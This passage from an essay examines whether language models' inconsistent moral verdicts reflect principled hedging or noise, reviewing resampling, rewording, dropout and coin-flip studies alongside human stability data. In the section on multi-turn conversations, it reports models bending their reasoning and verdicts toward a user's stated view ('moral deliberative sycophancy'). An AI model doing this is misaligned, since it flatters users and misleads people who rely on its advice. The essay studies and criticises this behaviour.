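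The split also does not occur in the systems with explicit credences, which give one verdict for each set of inputs, except perhaps in an exact tie. In MET, the selected strategy can change between runs, but no strategy on the list recommends such variation. An engineer who wanted a lottery could program one with set odds and a record of each draw, neither of which is provided by sampling a chatbot's words.

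A developer could collect a model's credences and scores once, store them, and have an ordinary program apply the rule. Repeated requests would then give the same verdict, or different verdicts with known probabilities. The stored numbers would still depend on how the developer had worded the questions. Asking a chatbot to state its credences would not ensure that it applied the rule, because it could write "60% utilitarianism" and then reach its verdict some other way.

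## Experiments that ask the same question again

An ordinary chat model has no stored credences to inspect, so researchers have to work from its answers. The simplest method is resampling, in which they give the model the same prompt many times and count the verdicts. The rules for moral uncertainty suggest four tests that could help show whether a split such as o3-mini's 71–29 on the footbridge case comes from a policy or from chance in the choice of words.

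### Four tests for telling hedging from noise

In the *credence test*, a researcher asks the model how likely each moral theory is to be true, then checks whether it gives each theory's verdict with matching frequency. The frequencies should match these credences under the sortition model, but under Nash bargaining they should match only for some fallback points, so a mismatch would not rule out every kind of bargaining.

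The *stability test* checks whether the frequencies stay the same when nothing morally relevant changes, for instance when a week passes or the two options swap places in the prompt. An agent who randomizes on purpose has no reason to change her odds in either case. But passing this test proves little, because a program that ignored the question and printed "Yes" 71% of the time would also pass.

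In the *compromise test*, a researcher repeats the question with a compromise option added. Susan's choice between two dying patients would work well, because a model that followed Nash bargaining should stop alternating between the patients when it is allowed to split the drug, while one that followed the sortition model should keep alternating. The researcher would also need a case where the middle option is bad, such as dividing the bricks between the two mine shafts, which kills all the animals. A model that picks the middle option there too probably just tends to choose middle options.

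In the *policy test*, the experimenter asks the model how it would answer if 100 people asked it the same question. If it says it would always refuse to push the bystander and then answers Yes 71 times, it isn't following the policy it described. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence that the model is following a policy, since it might predict its own answers without having any reason for them. A model that randomizes on purpose should also be willing to choose an explicit coin flip, but the models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* chose one much less often than people did.

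### Why answer frequencies may not be credences

The credence test assumes that answer frequencies reveal something about the model's own degrees of belief. The temperature setting gives one reason for doubt. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature before it converts them into probabilities. If "Yes" has probability p at a temperature of 1, and "No" is the only alternative, then at temperature T:

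P(Yes) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose p is 0.7. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the probability of "Yes" is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

| Temperature | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 39.6% |

The model, its training and the question are the same in every row. If the frequencies were credences, a user could remove all the model's moral doubts by changing the temperature. The formula is exact only when a single token settles the verdict. In a reasoning model, temperature also affects every step of the intermediate text, so its effect on the final split is harder to predict.

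A temperature of 1 is arguably the right setting, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But other settings can still change how often each answer appears. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to the point where their combined probability reaches a set level, and discards the rest. With that level at 0.9, a model with a 92–8 split between two answers would give the first one every time.

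*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) allows that answer frequencies could in principle indicate a model's credences, given a suitable temperature and sampling method, but argues that no known mechanism guarantees that they do. It also considers a model's reported confidence unreliable. This also weakens the credence test, because a mismatch might mean that the reported credences are wrong.

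A split could also come from the training text. Suppose 70% of the people who write about the footbridge case are certain that pushing is right, and 30% are certain that it is wrong. A model that imitated them accurately would answer Yes 70% of the time, even though none of the writers had any doubt. Disagreement among thoughtful people can be a good reason for one person to divide her credence between the views, but she has to treat the disagreement as evidence about who is right. A model can reproduce the proportions without doing that.

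Models don't reproduce the proportions of human verdicts very accurately either. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. They put each dilemma to each of ten models, including o3-mini, once for every human judgment of it, or 32 times on average. They compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts among people with the share from each model. The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models, which came closest.

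The gap grew to about 0.34 where people were almost evenly divided. If half of the commenters found an action acceptable, a gap of that size would mean the model called it acceptable in 84% or 16% of its answers. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on one verdict in such cases, usually "acceptable". Models also learn from the writing of people who don't use Reddit, so the study can't rule out the imitation theory. But it does show that the split in a model's answers is a poor estimate of how divided people are about a case and a doubtful measure of credence.

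### A survey of 28 models in 2023

The first large resampling survey of moral verdicts covered models that are now several generations old. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote 680 "high-ambiguity" scenarios with the help of an OpenAI model, each a choice between two unattractive actions, such as helping a terminally ill mother to end her life or refusing. They also used 687 easier scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian.

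"Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs" tested 28 models on each scenario with six forms of the question, made from three wordings and both orders of the two actions. For the ambiguous scenarios, each model answered each form ten times at a temperature of 1, giving up to 60 answers per scenario. For each form, the share of valid answers that favour an action estimates its "action likelihood". The average of that share across the six forms gives the "marginal action likelihood".

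They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always chooses the same action, about 0.72 bits for an 80–20 split and 1 bit for a 50–50 split. A separate score measures how consistent the answers are across the six forms. Without it, a model that always picked the first action listed would look completely undecided, because it would choose each action in three of the six forms and so have an entropy of 1 bit. Within each form, however, its entropy would be 0, and its consistency score would also be 0.

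On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were highly uncertain. Seven were more decided, splitting their answers about 80–20 on average. Four of those seven (OpenAI's GPT-4, two Claude models from Anthropic and Google's PaLM 2) tended to favour the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four strongly favoured refusing to help the mother die and continuing a revolution that would cost lives but might free many people. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave the commercial models these shared leanings, though they did not test this.

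Some of the apparent uncertainty comes from the scoring. When a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, the researchers recorded a likelihood of 0.5 for that form. A refusal therefore counted the same as an even split, although a model that always refuses is quite consistent.

The survey is relevant mainly to the stability test. Several open-source models were uncertain but consistent across the six question forms, as a model with a fixed lottery would be. But a model that chose at random would get the same result, and Scherrer and colleagues included one on their chart for comparison. They think the open-source models lacked strong leanings because their developers trained them only on academic tasks. The other three tests would have required a third answer option, or questions about the model's credences and its policy.

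### Doubt about one case and differences between cases

A model can give mixed answers across a set of cases without being in doubt about any of them. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, distinguished mixed answers from doubt using scenarios based on the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They tested 32 open models, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on nine moral dimensions, including the number of people, their ages, and whether the car has to swerve.

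They didn't need to resample. They started each reply with the word "Case" and read off the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. This is like sampling that token an unlimited number of times at a temperature of 1. If p is the probability of "1", the entropy of the answer to one scenario is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With E standing for the average over all scenarios, they split the total as follows:

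H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I

The left side is total entropy, which measures how mixed the answers are over the whole set. E[H(p)] is conditional entropy, the model's average uncertainty about a single scenario. The remainder, I, is mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on the scenario. Three imaginary models, each given two scenarios, show how these quantities differ.

| Probability of "1" in each scenario | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
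|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two models have the same total entropy, but only the first is evenly split on each case. Verdict variability concerns different answers to the same case, so the relevant part of the total is conditional entropy.

Kwon and colleagues then added randomness inside the models with dropout, which switches off a random share of the links a model uses to relate the words in a prompt. Developers normally use dropout only during training. At rates of 5% and 10%, total entropy and mutual information rose, while conditional entropy stayed almost the same. So dropout made the answers more mixed across the set of scenarios and more dependent on the scenario, but the models' average certainty about each scenario barely changed.

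The researchers also measured how closely each model agreed with people. For each of the nine dimensions, they estimated how much a feature such as being young raises the chance that people spare someone, and did the same for each model. They then calculated the distance between the human and model estimates. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people, 7 moved further away and 1 stayed the same. The distance fell from 0.703 to 0.550 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 1.808 to 1.300 for Qwen3-1.7B.

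The models whose mutual information rose most tended to improve most. Kwon and colleagues conclude that lower confidence brings models closer to human moral intuitions. Their breakdown gives reason to doubt this, because uncertainty about individual cases hardly changed. Going from the third imaginary model, which always chooses "1", to the second, which responds to the scenario, would produce the same pattern, even though both are equally uncertain about each case.

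Agreement with people can improve without hedging. Qwen3-8B tended to save the smaller group before dropout and leaned more towards saving the larger one afterwards, so it came closer to people by changing which option it favoured. Agreement fell on some dimensions, such as age and species. Kwon and colleagues warn that more variable choices may be undesirable when the stakes are high, and they would prefer models to learn uncertainty from their training data.

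Dropout leaves the moral case unchanged, so the models fail the stability test when it shifts their preferences. The failure is mild, because dropout alters the model itself, and few people would expect steady judgment from someone whose brain had been disturbed. The models' confidence before dropout is more revealing, because most models were about equally confident about saving more lives and about whether the car should swerve, while people strongly prefer to save more lives but are unsure about swerving. If moral doubt caused the models' split answers, those answers should be more evenly split on swerving, the question people find harder.

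### Resampling newer models

More recent studies find that many models repeat their moral verdicts most of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 answers from each of four models on 200 everyday quarrels, with five possible verdicts. They measured entropy on a scale from 0, when all 15 answers agree, to 1, when the answers are spread evenly over the five verdicts. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. One dissenting answer in 15 gives about 0.15, so even the least consistent model usually varied little.

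The researchers used a temperature of 0.4, however, which would turn a 70–30 split into about 89–11, so the models would probably have varied more at a temperature of 1. Cases with more varied answers were also more likely to change verdict when reworded. This would make sense if those cases were near-ties for the model. It gives less support to the idea that the model randomizes deliberately, which should keep the odds fixed across rewordings.

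Himmelreich's repeated requests test stability more strictly, because even the wording stayed the same. GPT-4o's share of Yes answers on the trolley problem fell by more than half in nine days. If the model had a policy of randomizing, its odds changed without any new moral argument or evidence in the prompt. If the software around the model caused the drop instead, the frequencies describe the whole service and can't be read as the model's own credences.

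Sampling costs limit how precise such studies can be. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) covers 78 dilemmas and eight models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Token probabilities aren't available for Sonnet, so the researchers estimated its initial position on each dilemma from 20 answers at a temperature of 1. They left Sonnet out of a later experiment because repeated sampling at every turn of a conversation would have cost too much.

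Twenty answers are enough to detect a strong leaning, but too few for the credence test. If a model had a 70% chance of answering Yes to a yes-or-no question, the share of Yes answers in a batch of 20 would usually fall between 50% and 90%. A researcher would need about 320 answers to estimate that chance to within 5 percentage points. With far fewer, she could easily mistake a model with a reported credence of 0.6 and a 70% chance of answering Yes for one whose answers match its credences.

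Contradictions can also appear when a prompt specifies which moral theory to use. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) assigned three smaller models one theory at a time, varied the prompts, and found contradictions in up to 78% of the answer pairs they compared. If the models followed the instruction, uncertainty about which theory is right can't explain these contradictions, but uncertainty about how to apply the assigned theory might.

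### How often people change their own answers

People also give different verdicts when they see the same case again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save five. The participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from favouring the act to opposing it or the reverse.

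On the footbridge case, 10% of participants changed sides, and another 12% moved to or from the neutral midpoint. o3-mini's answers to that case split 71% to 29%, so two of them would differ about 41% of the time (2 × 0.71 × 0.29). By this comparison, o3-mini is much less stable than people are on average, while GPT-4o, which answered No every time, is more stable. The comparison is rough because people may remember their earlier answers, and the human figure includes many participants with firm views.

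*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for kidney allocation. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their details to make repeated pairs harder to recognize. In controversial cases, people departed from their usual choice about 10–18% of the time. In the larger of the two experiments (82 participants), people repeated their choices in uncontroversial cases about 99% of the time. Answers were less stable when people took longer or found the choice more difficult.

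In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers changed about 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and again changed more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others changed in ways that looked random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive.

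Human answers therefore vary most on difficult cases, as expected if the options were nearly tied. But this doesn't make the variation rational. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. A change of mind may still be reasonable if it follows a good argument, so they brought 241 of their participants back for a third session to look for signs of such changes.

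The study found few signs that participants changed sides because they had been persuaded. People who had changed sides between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change again, whereas someone persuaded by an argument should tend to keep the new view. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for about 19% of the changes of side between the first two sessions. This is a human counterpart of the policy test, and most of the people who changed sides could not give a reason.

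A good reason for changing a verdict is even less likely when a model receives identical requests. Human inconsistency may still contribute to a model's split verdicts. Keswani and colleagues ask whether developers should train on a person's earlier answer, later answer or some mixture when that person's moral preferences change. If the training data contain both answers, a model can learn a split from people who were simply inconsistent.

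## Experiments that change the wording

Verdicts that change with the wording of a question are harder to defend as hedging than verdicts that change between identical requests. A 71–29 split across repeats of a single prompt could come from a lottery with set odds. But the rules for moral uncertainty all use only the options, the agent's credences, the theories' scores or rankings, and sometimes a fallback. They don't use an option's label or its place in the prompt, so a lottery between theories would give an option the same chance whether it was called "Case 1" or "(A)".

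Ties are a partial exception, because an agent may break them by always taking the option she reads first. But this habit isn't the same as randomizing over theories, and it is a mistake when one option is clearly better.

### Separating wording from chance

The entropy calculation that separates doubt about one case from differences between cases also works for several wordings of one case. Total entropy then measures how mixed the verdicts are across all the wordings. Some of that entropy remains when the wording stays fixed, and the rest comes from differences between wordings.

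| | Yes, first wording | Yes, second wording | Total entropy | Remains with wording fixed | Comes from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

Both models answer Yes half the time overall, so a researcher who pooled the answers could not tell them apart. Model 1 usually gives the same answer to a given wording, and differences in wording account for about 0.53 of the 1 bit of entropy in its answers. Model 2 answers as if it were flipping a fair coin, whatever the wording. As with the stability test, a zero in the last column doesn't prove that a model has a policy, but a large number there rules out a lottery with fixed odds.

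The same calculation works for Himmelreich's o3-mini counts. The model's 71 Yes answers to the described footbridge dilemma and 53 to the named one give a total entropy of about 0.96 bits, of which only about 0.03 comes from the wording. His third wording mostly produced refusals. If a refusal counts as a third answer and the three wordings are weighted equally, the total rises to 1.56 bits, of which 0.72 comes from the wording. The result therefore depends on which wordings a researcher tries, and using two similar prompts can make a model look much more stable than it is.

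### Changing labels and order

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used 50,000 self-driving-car dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine. In their original prompt, they asked whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" was better, with each case describing who would die and who would survive. They wrote seven variations that kept the dilemma the same, then repeated all eight versions with the labels "(A)" and "(B)", making 16 prompts. The table shows the share of choices that three open models changed from the original prompt.

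| Change to the prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put vertical bars between its parts | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| Ask which case is better "for you" | 10.7% | 36.0% | 13.9% |
| Use "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 38.3% | 36.4% | 19.8% |
| Swap the two labels | 10.0% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Swap the two descriptions | 78.2% | 43.1% | 19.3% |

Random choice with fixed odds can't explain the largest of these numbers. If a model chooses one of two options with probability p, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. Mistral-7B changed 78% of its choices when the descriptions swapped places, so the swap must have changed its odds.

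Smaller numbers are harder to interpret because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed anyway. But for Llama-3.1-70B, the vertical bars changed only 11% of choices, so chance is unlikely to explain the 37% that changed when the labels were swapped. This model gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in 12.6% of cases, compared with 1.3% for Llama-3-8B and none for the older Llama-2-7B. Even a model with a 95% chance of giving its usual answer each time would do this in only 44% of cases.

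Near-ties could explain some of this, but probably not all. Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 cases to isolate the number of people at risk. Each variation of the prompt had two versions, one with each set of labels, and they counted a case as changed unless both versions led to the same choice as the original prompt. On average, 45% of these cases changed for Llama-3-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B, yet few moral theories treat killing more people and killing fewer as a tie. Llama-3.1-70B was more consistent on these cases, and was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets.

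A model's preference for an answer label can also look like a moral view. Oh and Demberg found that in an earlier dataset of this kind, choosing "Case 1" spared old people in 6,385 scenarios and young people in 2,071. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour the old. The Royal Society's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a news release about chatbots and self-driving-car dilemmas, describes the same study, so it adds no independent evidence.

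Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, removed nearly all randomness from the answers by recording the most probable answer from ten open models and setting the temperature to 0 for two commercial ones. They then swapped the options' letters, descriptions or both in the scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues had written. The average consistency score was 84.8% in the easy scenarios and 60.7% in the ambiguous ones. In the ambiguous scenarios, GPT-3.5-turbo kept its choice 53.9% of the time when the options had the letters A and B, and 71.6% when they had no letters. Llama-2-13B tended to answer "B" whatever B stood for. These models are several generations old, but random sampling can't explain their inconsistency.

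### Retelling everyday quarrels

People who ask for advice rarely offer lettered options, so changes to the story matter more in practice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva started from 2,939 posts written between January and March 2025 on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was to blame. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather.
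- Two point-of-view edits retold the story without the forum's jargon, in the first or the third person.
- Six persuasion edits added a line about how the narrator or other people saw the quarrel, such as "I feel like I messed up here."

Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict. Four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed and, for comparison, how often the verdict differed across three identical runs on the original post.

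| Model | Identical runs disagreed | Surface edits | Persuasion edits | Point-of-view edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |

Surface edits probably do have a small effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat it as noise because, across the four models, it is no larger than the disagreement between identical runs. But for GPT-4.1, the effect is almost twice as large as that disagreement. The first column also overstates the noise, because three runs have more chances to disagree with one another than a single new answer has to differ from the usual one.

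The point-of-view edits had a much larger effect. The third-person version changed 27.3% of verdicts. The first-person version changed 21.3%, even though it kept the same narrator and replaced the forum's language, for example by turning "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" into "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Much of the effect may therefore come from dropping the forum's conventions and the instructions that went with them, rather than from changing the narrator.

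Some persuasion edits backfired. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. When the edited post ended instead with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Of all the verdicts that changed after an edit to the story, 58% switched between blaming and clearing the narrator.

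Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for a verdict on 100 unedited posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, a separate part of the prompt where developers set a chatbot's task, changed 22.5%. Neither change added facts about the quarrels. The sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including the ones that change most easily, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

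GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions were moved, although repeated runs with the same prompt had agreed on 96% of posts. This resembles Model 1 in the entropy example, which is consistent under each wording but can reach different verdicts under different wordings. Reasoning at length didn't prevent such changes either. Even o3-mini, the steadiest of four reasoning models, changed 17.2% of its verdicts.

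When the researchers removed the instructions and let the models give free advice, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This comparison is less reliable, because another model had to sort the advice into verdicts, and two human readers doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time. Asking for advice is also different from asking who is to blame.

### Arguing with a model over several turns

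Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested four newer models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) in 48,000 simulated conversations with a user. In each conversation, the user described one of 200 dilemmas, gave a reason for an action and a reason against it, and then asked "So what do I do?" Another model rated the advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). It gave exactly the same rating as human readers 86% of the time.

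The models handled new information fairly well. A remark about the weather had no effect, while a relevant new fact moved the average rating by up to 0.66 points. But reversing the order of the two reasons also flipped the advice between for and against in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model, and giving the reasons in two messages instead of one did so in 10–24%. The temperature was 0, so chance is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one. Chance also wouldn't explain why the advice tended to follow whichever reason came last.

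In some conversations, the user began by saying whether they thought they should perform the action. The Gemini and GPT models moved towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, which is 2–6.5% of the scale. In individual cases the shift reached 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

The justifications also changed. Replies argued for the user's preferred view more often after the user had stated it, especially in the next message. In one exchange, a user wanted to buy cheap supplies made in sweatshops for a charity event. Gemini 3.1 Pro called this leaning "completely understandable" and listed reasons in its favour before giving the other side. Tennant and colleagues call this pattern moral deliberative sycophancy, in which the model fits both its reasoning and its verdict to what the user already thinks.

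A small shift towards the user is not obviously irrational, because another person's opinion could count as weak evidence. But these users gave no reasons, and one more opinion should add very little to a model trained on the arguments of millions of people. A model that treated the opinion as evidence would also not need to find new arguments for it. Even if the shift were reasonable, it would be a change in credence rather than a random choice between moral theories.

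### Whether a rewording can carry moral information

The best defense of the models is that few rewordings are morally neutral. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that even their careful retellings can subtly change who seems responsible, how clear someone's intentions are, or how close the people seem, and that such things can be morally relevant. A first-person account of a quarrel is one party's testimony, so a reader may reasonably allow for bias. The same events told in the third person look more like an established record. Under Nash bargaining, a rewording can also matter by changing the apparent fallback.

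If the reply is right about a particular rewording, the new information should explain the direction in which verdicts move. The point-of-view edits partly meet this condition. They moved verdicts away from blaming one person and towards blaming everyone or no one, which is a plausible response to a story that no longer reads as one side's complaint. Surface edits moved verdicts in both directions about equally, as noise would.

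The order of reasons in a conversation may carry some information. Someone who raises an objection after hearing a model's advice may be signalling that the objection matters to them, and Tennant and colleagues mention that users might bring up considerations later to persuade the model. This would fit their finding that order had a significant effect on the average rating only when the reasons came in separate messages. But the simulated users followed a fixed script, and the final set of reasons was the same in both orders. The reply that a change in wording can carry information is even weaker for labels, since "(A)" has no moral content that "Case 1" lacks.

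For comparison, in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) changed the facts rather than the wording. They gave dozens of models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, with one to five people in each group. A second model sorted the reasons in each reply into consequentialist ones, such as saving the most lives, and deontological ones, such as treating everyone equally. Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

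Responding to group size is reasonable. Under expected choiceworthiness, adding people to one group raises the stakes according to utilitarianism and can change which option is best, even if the agent's credences stay the same. But the shift in reasons doesn't show that the models weigh theories against each other. Saving the most lives can only be a reason when one group is larger, so a model with a single fixed theory could produce the same pattern.

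Samway and colleagues also varied whether models gave their decision or their reasons first, an order that carries no moral information. In dilemmas with unequal groups, models saved the larger group 64% of the time when asked for the decision first and 79% when asked for the reasons first. The people and the numbers were the same both times, so the reply can't explain the difference. Reasoning first may lead to better decisions, but that would justify always asking for the reasons first, not giving some users a verdict reached with reflection and others one reached without it.

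## Evidence on stating uncertainty instead of changing the answer

A model that is unsure which moral theory is right can give everyone the same verdict and say how unsure it is. In the two-theory example, it might reply, "Choose B. A is somewhat more likely to be right, but if B is right, choosing A would be a much worse mistake." Besides the verdict, the reader learns about the model's doubt and the reasons for both, which a bare "B" from a hidden lottery would leave out.

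### What a steady answer can tell the user

In this example, the question "How sure are you?" has two correct answers. The model has a credence of only 0.4 that B is the better option. But if it maximizes expected choiceworthiness and treats the scores as accurate, it can be almost certain that B is the option to choose. A useful answer states both separately, because the 40% alone would make the advice sound foolish and the near-certainty alone would hide the moral doubt.

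Knowing the credences also lets the user check the advice. B has the higher expected choiceworthiness as long as the credence in Theory 1 is below 75%, so a user who is told it is 60% can see that a modest change in credence wouldn't alter the verdict. She can also use her own numbers. If she thinks B is worth 10 points on Theory 2 instead of 30, A has the higher expected choiceworthiness, 6 to 4.

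Such an answer can be a compromise, like option C in the earlier example. A deontologist might prefer a "Yes" that explains the case against pushing the bystander over a bare "Yes", and a utilitarian might prefer a "No" that mentions the five deaths over a bare "No". A researcher who accepts only "Yes" or "No" removes this option. But the compromise is only in the advice, because the user on the bridge must still either push or not.

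### People who may flip a coin

An experiment with people shows how much indecision a forced choice can hide. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked online participants the same 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", while another group of 60 had to name a patient. The table shows how many answers went to the patient with more votes on each question, to the other patient, and to the coin.

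| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |
| Forced choice | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |

If the people who flipped a coin had no leaning, forcing them to choose would have split their 275 answers evenly, and the more popular patients would have received 77% of the votes. If they had leaned the same way as everyone else, those patients would have received 89%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses. Assuming the two groups had similar views, about 70% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient.

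Many people who flip the coin therefore seem to have a leaning that they would rather not act on. When the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to pick one. Most flipped the coin when that was an option. A survey without the coin would have shown a near-consensus for the lighter drinker, even though most people didn't want that difference to decide between the patients.

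McElfresh and colleagues also wrote down mathematical models of this behaviour. Each possible answer has a score, S, and the chance of giving answer r is:

P(r) = e^S(r) / (e^S(patient 1) + e^S(patient 2) + e^S(coin))

In the simplest model, people flip a coin when the two patients seem nearly equal. Each patient's score is their advantage over the other, and the coin's score is fixed. If patient 1 is ahead by 0.5 and the coin scores 1, a person chooses patient 1 with probability 33%, patient 2 with 12%, and the coin with 55%. Without the coin, she might redraw until she gets a patient, which gives 73% to 27%, or replace each coin flip with a random choice between the patients, which gives 60% to 40%.

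The 73–27 split is close to o3-mini's 71–29 on the footbridge case, yet it describes a person who would usually prefer not to choose. So we can't tell from a split between two permitted answers whether a third would have been more common than either, though o3-mini may not work the same way as this person.

People also flip the coin for different reasons. In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues tested how well several models fitted the choices of 106 people who had chosen the coin at least once. The near-equality model, in which people flip when the patients seem about equal, fitted best for 29 of them. A model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving fitted best for 22. For another 11, the best fit was a model in which people flip when one patient is much better than the other, which is hard to explain as doubt about a close case. A coin flip therefore does not clearly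 express uncertainty unless the respondent also gives a reason.

### Models that rarely take the coin

*Who Gets the Kidney?* gave 14 similar choices to models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 60 times each. The prompt listed three answers: choose patient A, flip a coin, or choose patient B. The models rarely chose the coin flip. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did.

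Models still seldom chose the third option when the researchers replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash expressed indecision. The low rates are therefore unlikely to come only from a dislike of gambling with a patient's life.

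A model can split its choices between two patients yet never choose a coin flip when offered one. In one question, both patients were 32-year-old non-drinkers, but one had one dependent and the other had two. When it had to choose a patient, Gemini 1.5 Pro split its answers 48–52 at a temperature of 1, and 5–5 over ten runs at a temperature of 0. When the prompt offered a coin flip, the model never chose it in any of the 14 cases at a temperature of 0. This is evidence against deliberate randomizing, since an agent that wanted even odds could have chosen the coin flip. However, ten runs is a small sample, and each run included the model's answers to earlier questions, which may have influenced its choice.

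With those earlier answers removed, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin every time in two of the cases where the patients differed only in their drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so in one such case. The models can therefore express indecision consistently by openly recommending a lottery, but whether they do so may depend on the rest of the conversation.

Raising the temperature makes a model's word choice more random, but does not reliably make it express doubt. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but they also often produced gibberish, and the researchers had to resample until a clear decision appeared. Four of the other models never chose the coin at that temperature.

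Training is more effective at changing how often models express indecision. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 decisions in which people could choose a patient or flip a coin. None of the models had expressed indecision before training, but afterwards they did so in a substantial share of answers. However, in more than 60% of those answers, the person had chosen a patient, and the models failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

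If people flipped about 30% of the time, as in the smaller survey, a model that flipped at random would make about 70% of its flips in cases where people didn't flip. Given these error rates, the trained models may have learned roughly how often people hesitate but little about when. Some errors were unavoidable because people differ in what makes them hesitate.

### What calibration can mean in ethics

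A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the claims she makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested current models on questions with known answers and found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Nobody can run this test on the footbridge dilemma, because there is no answer key for whether pushing is right, so judging stated uncertainty about moral questions requires some other standard.

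One possibility is coherence with the model's own credences. In the two-theory example, the model should be 60% confident that A is better. It also shouldn't be more confident that someone ought to push than that pushing is permissible.
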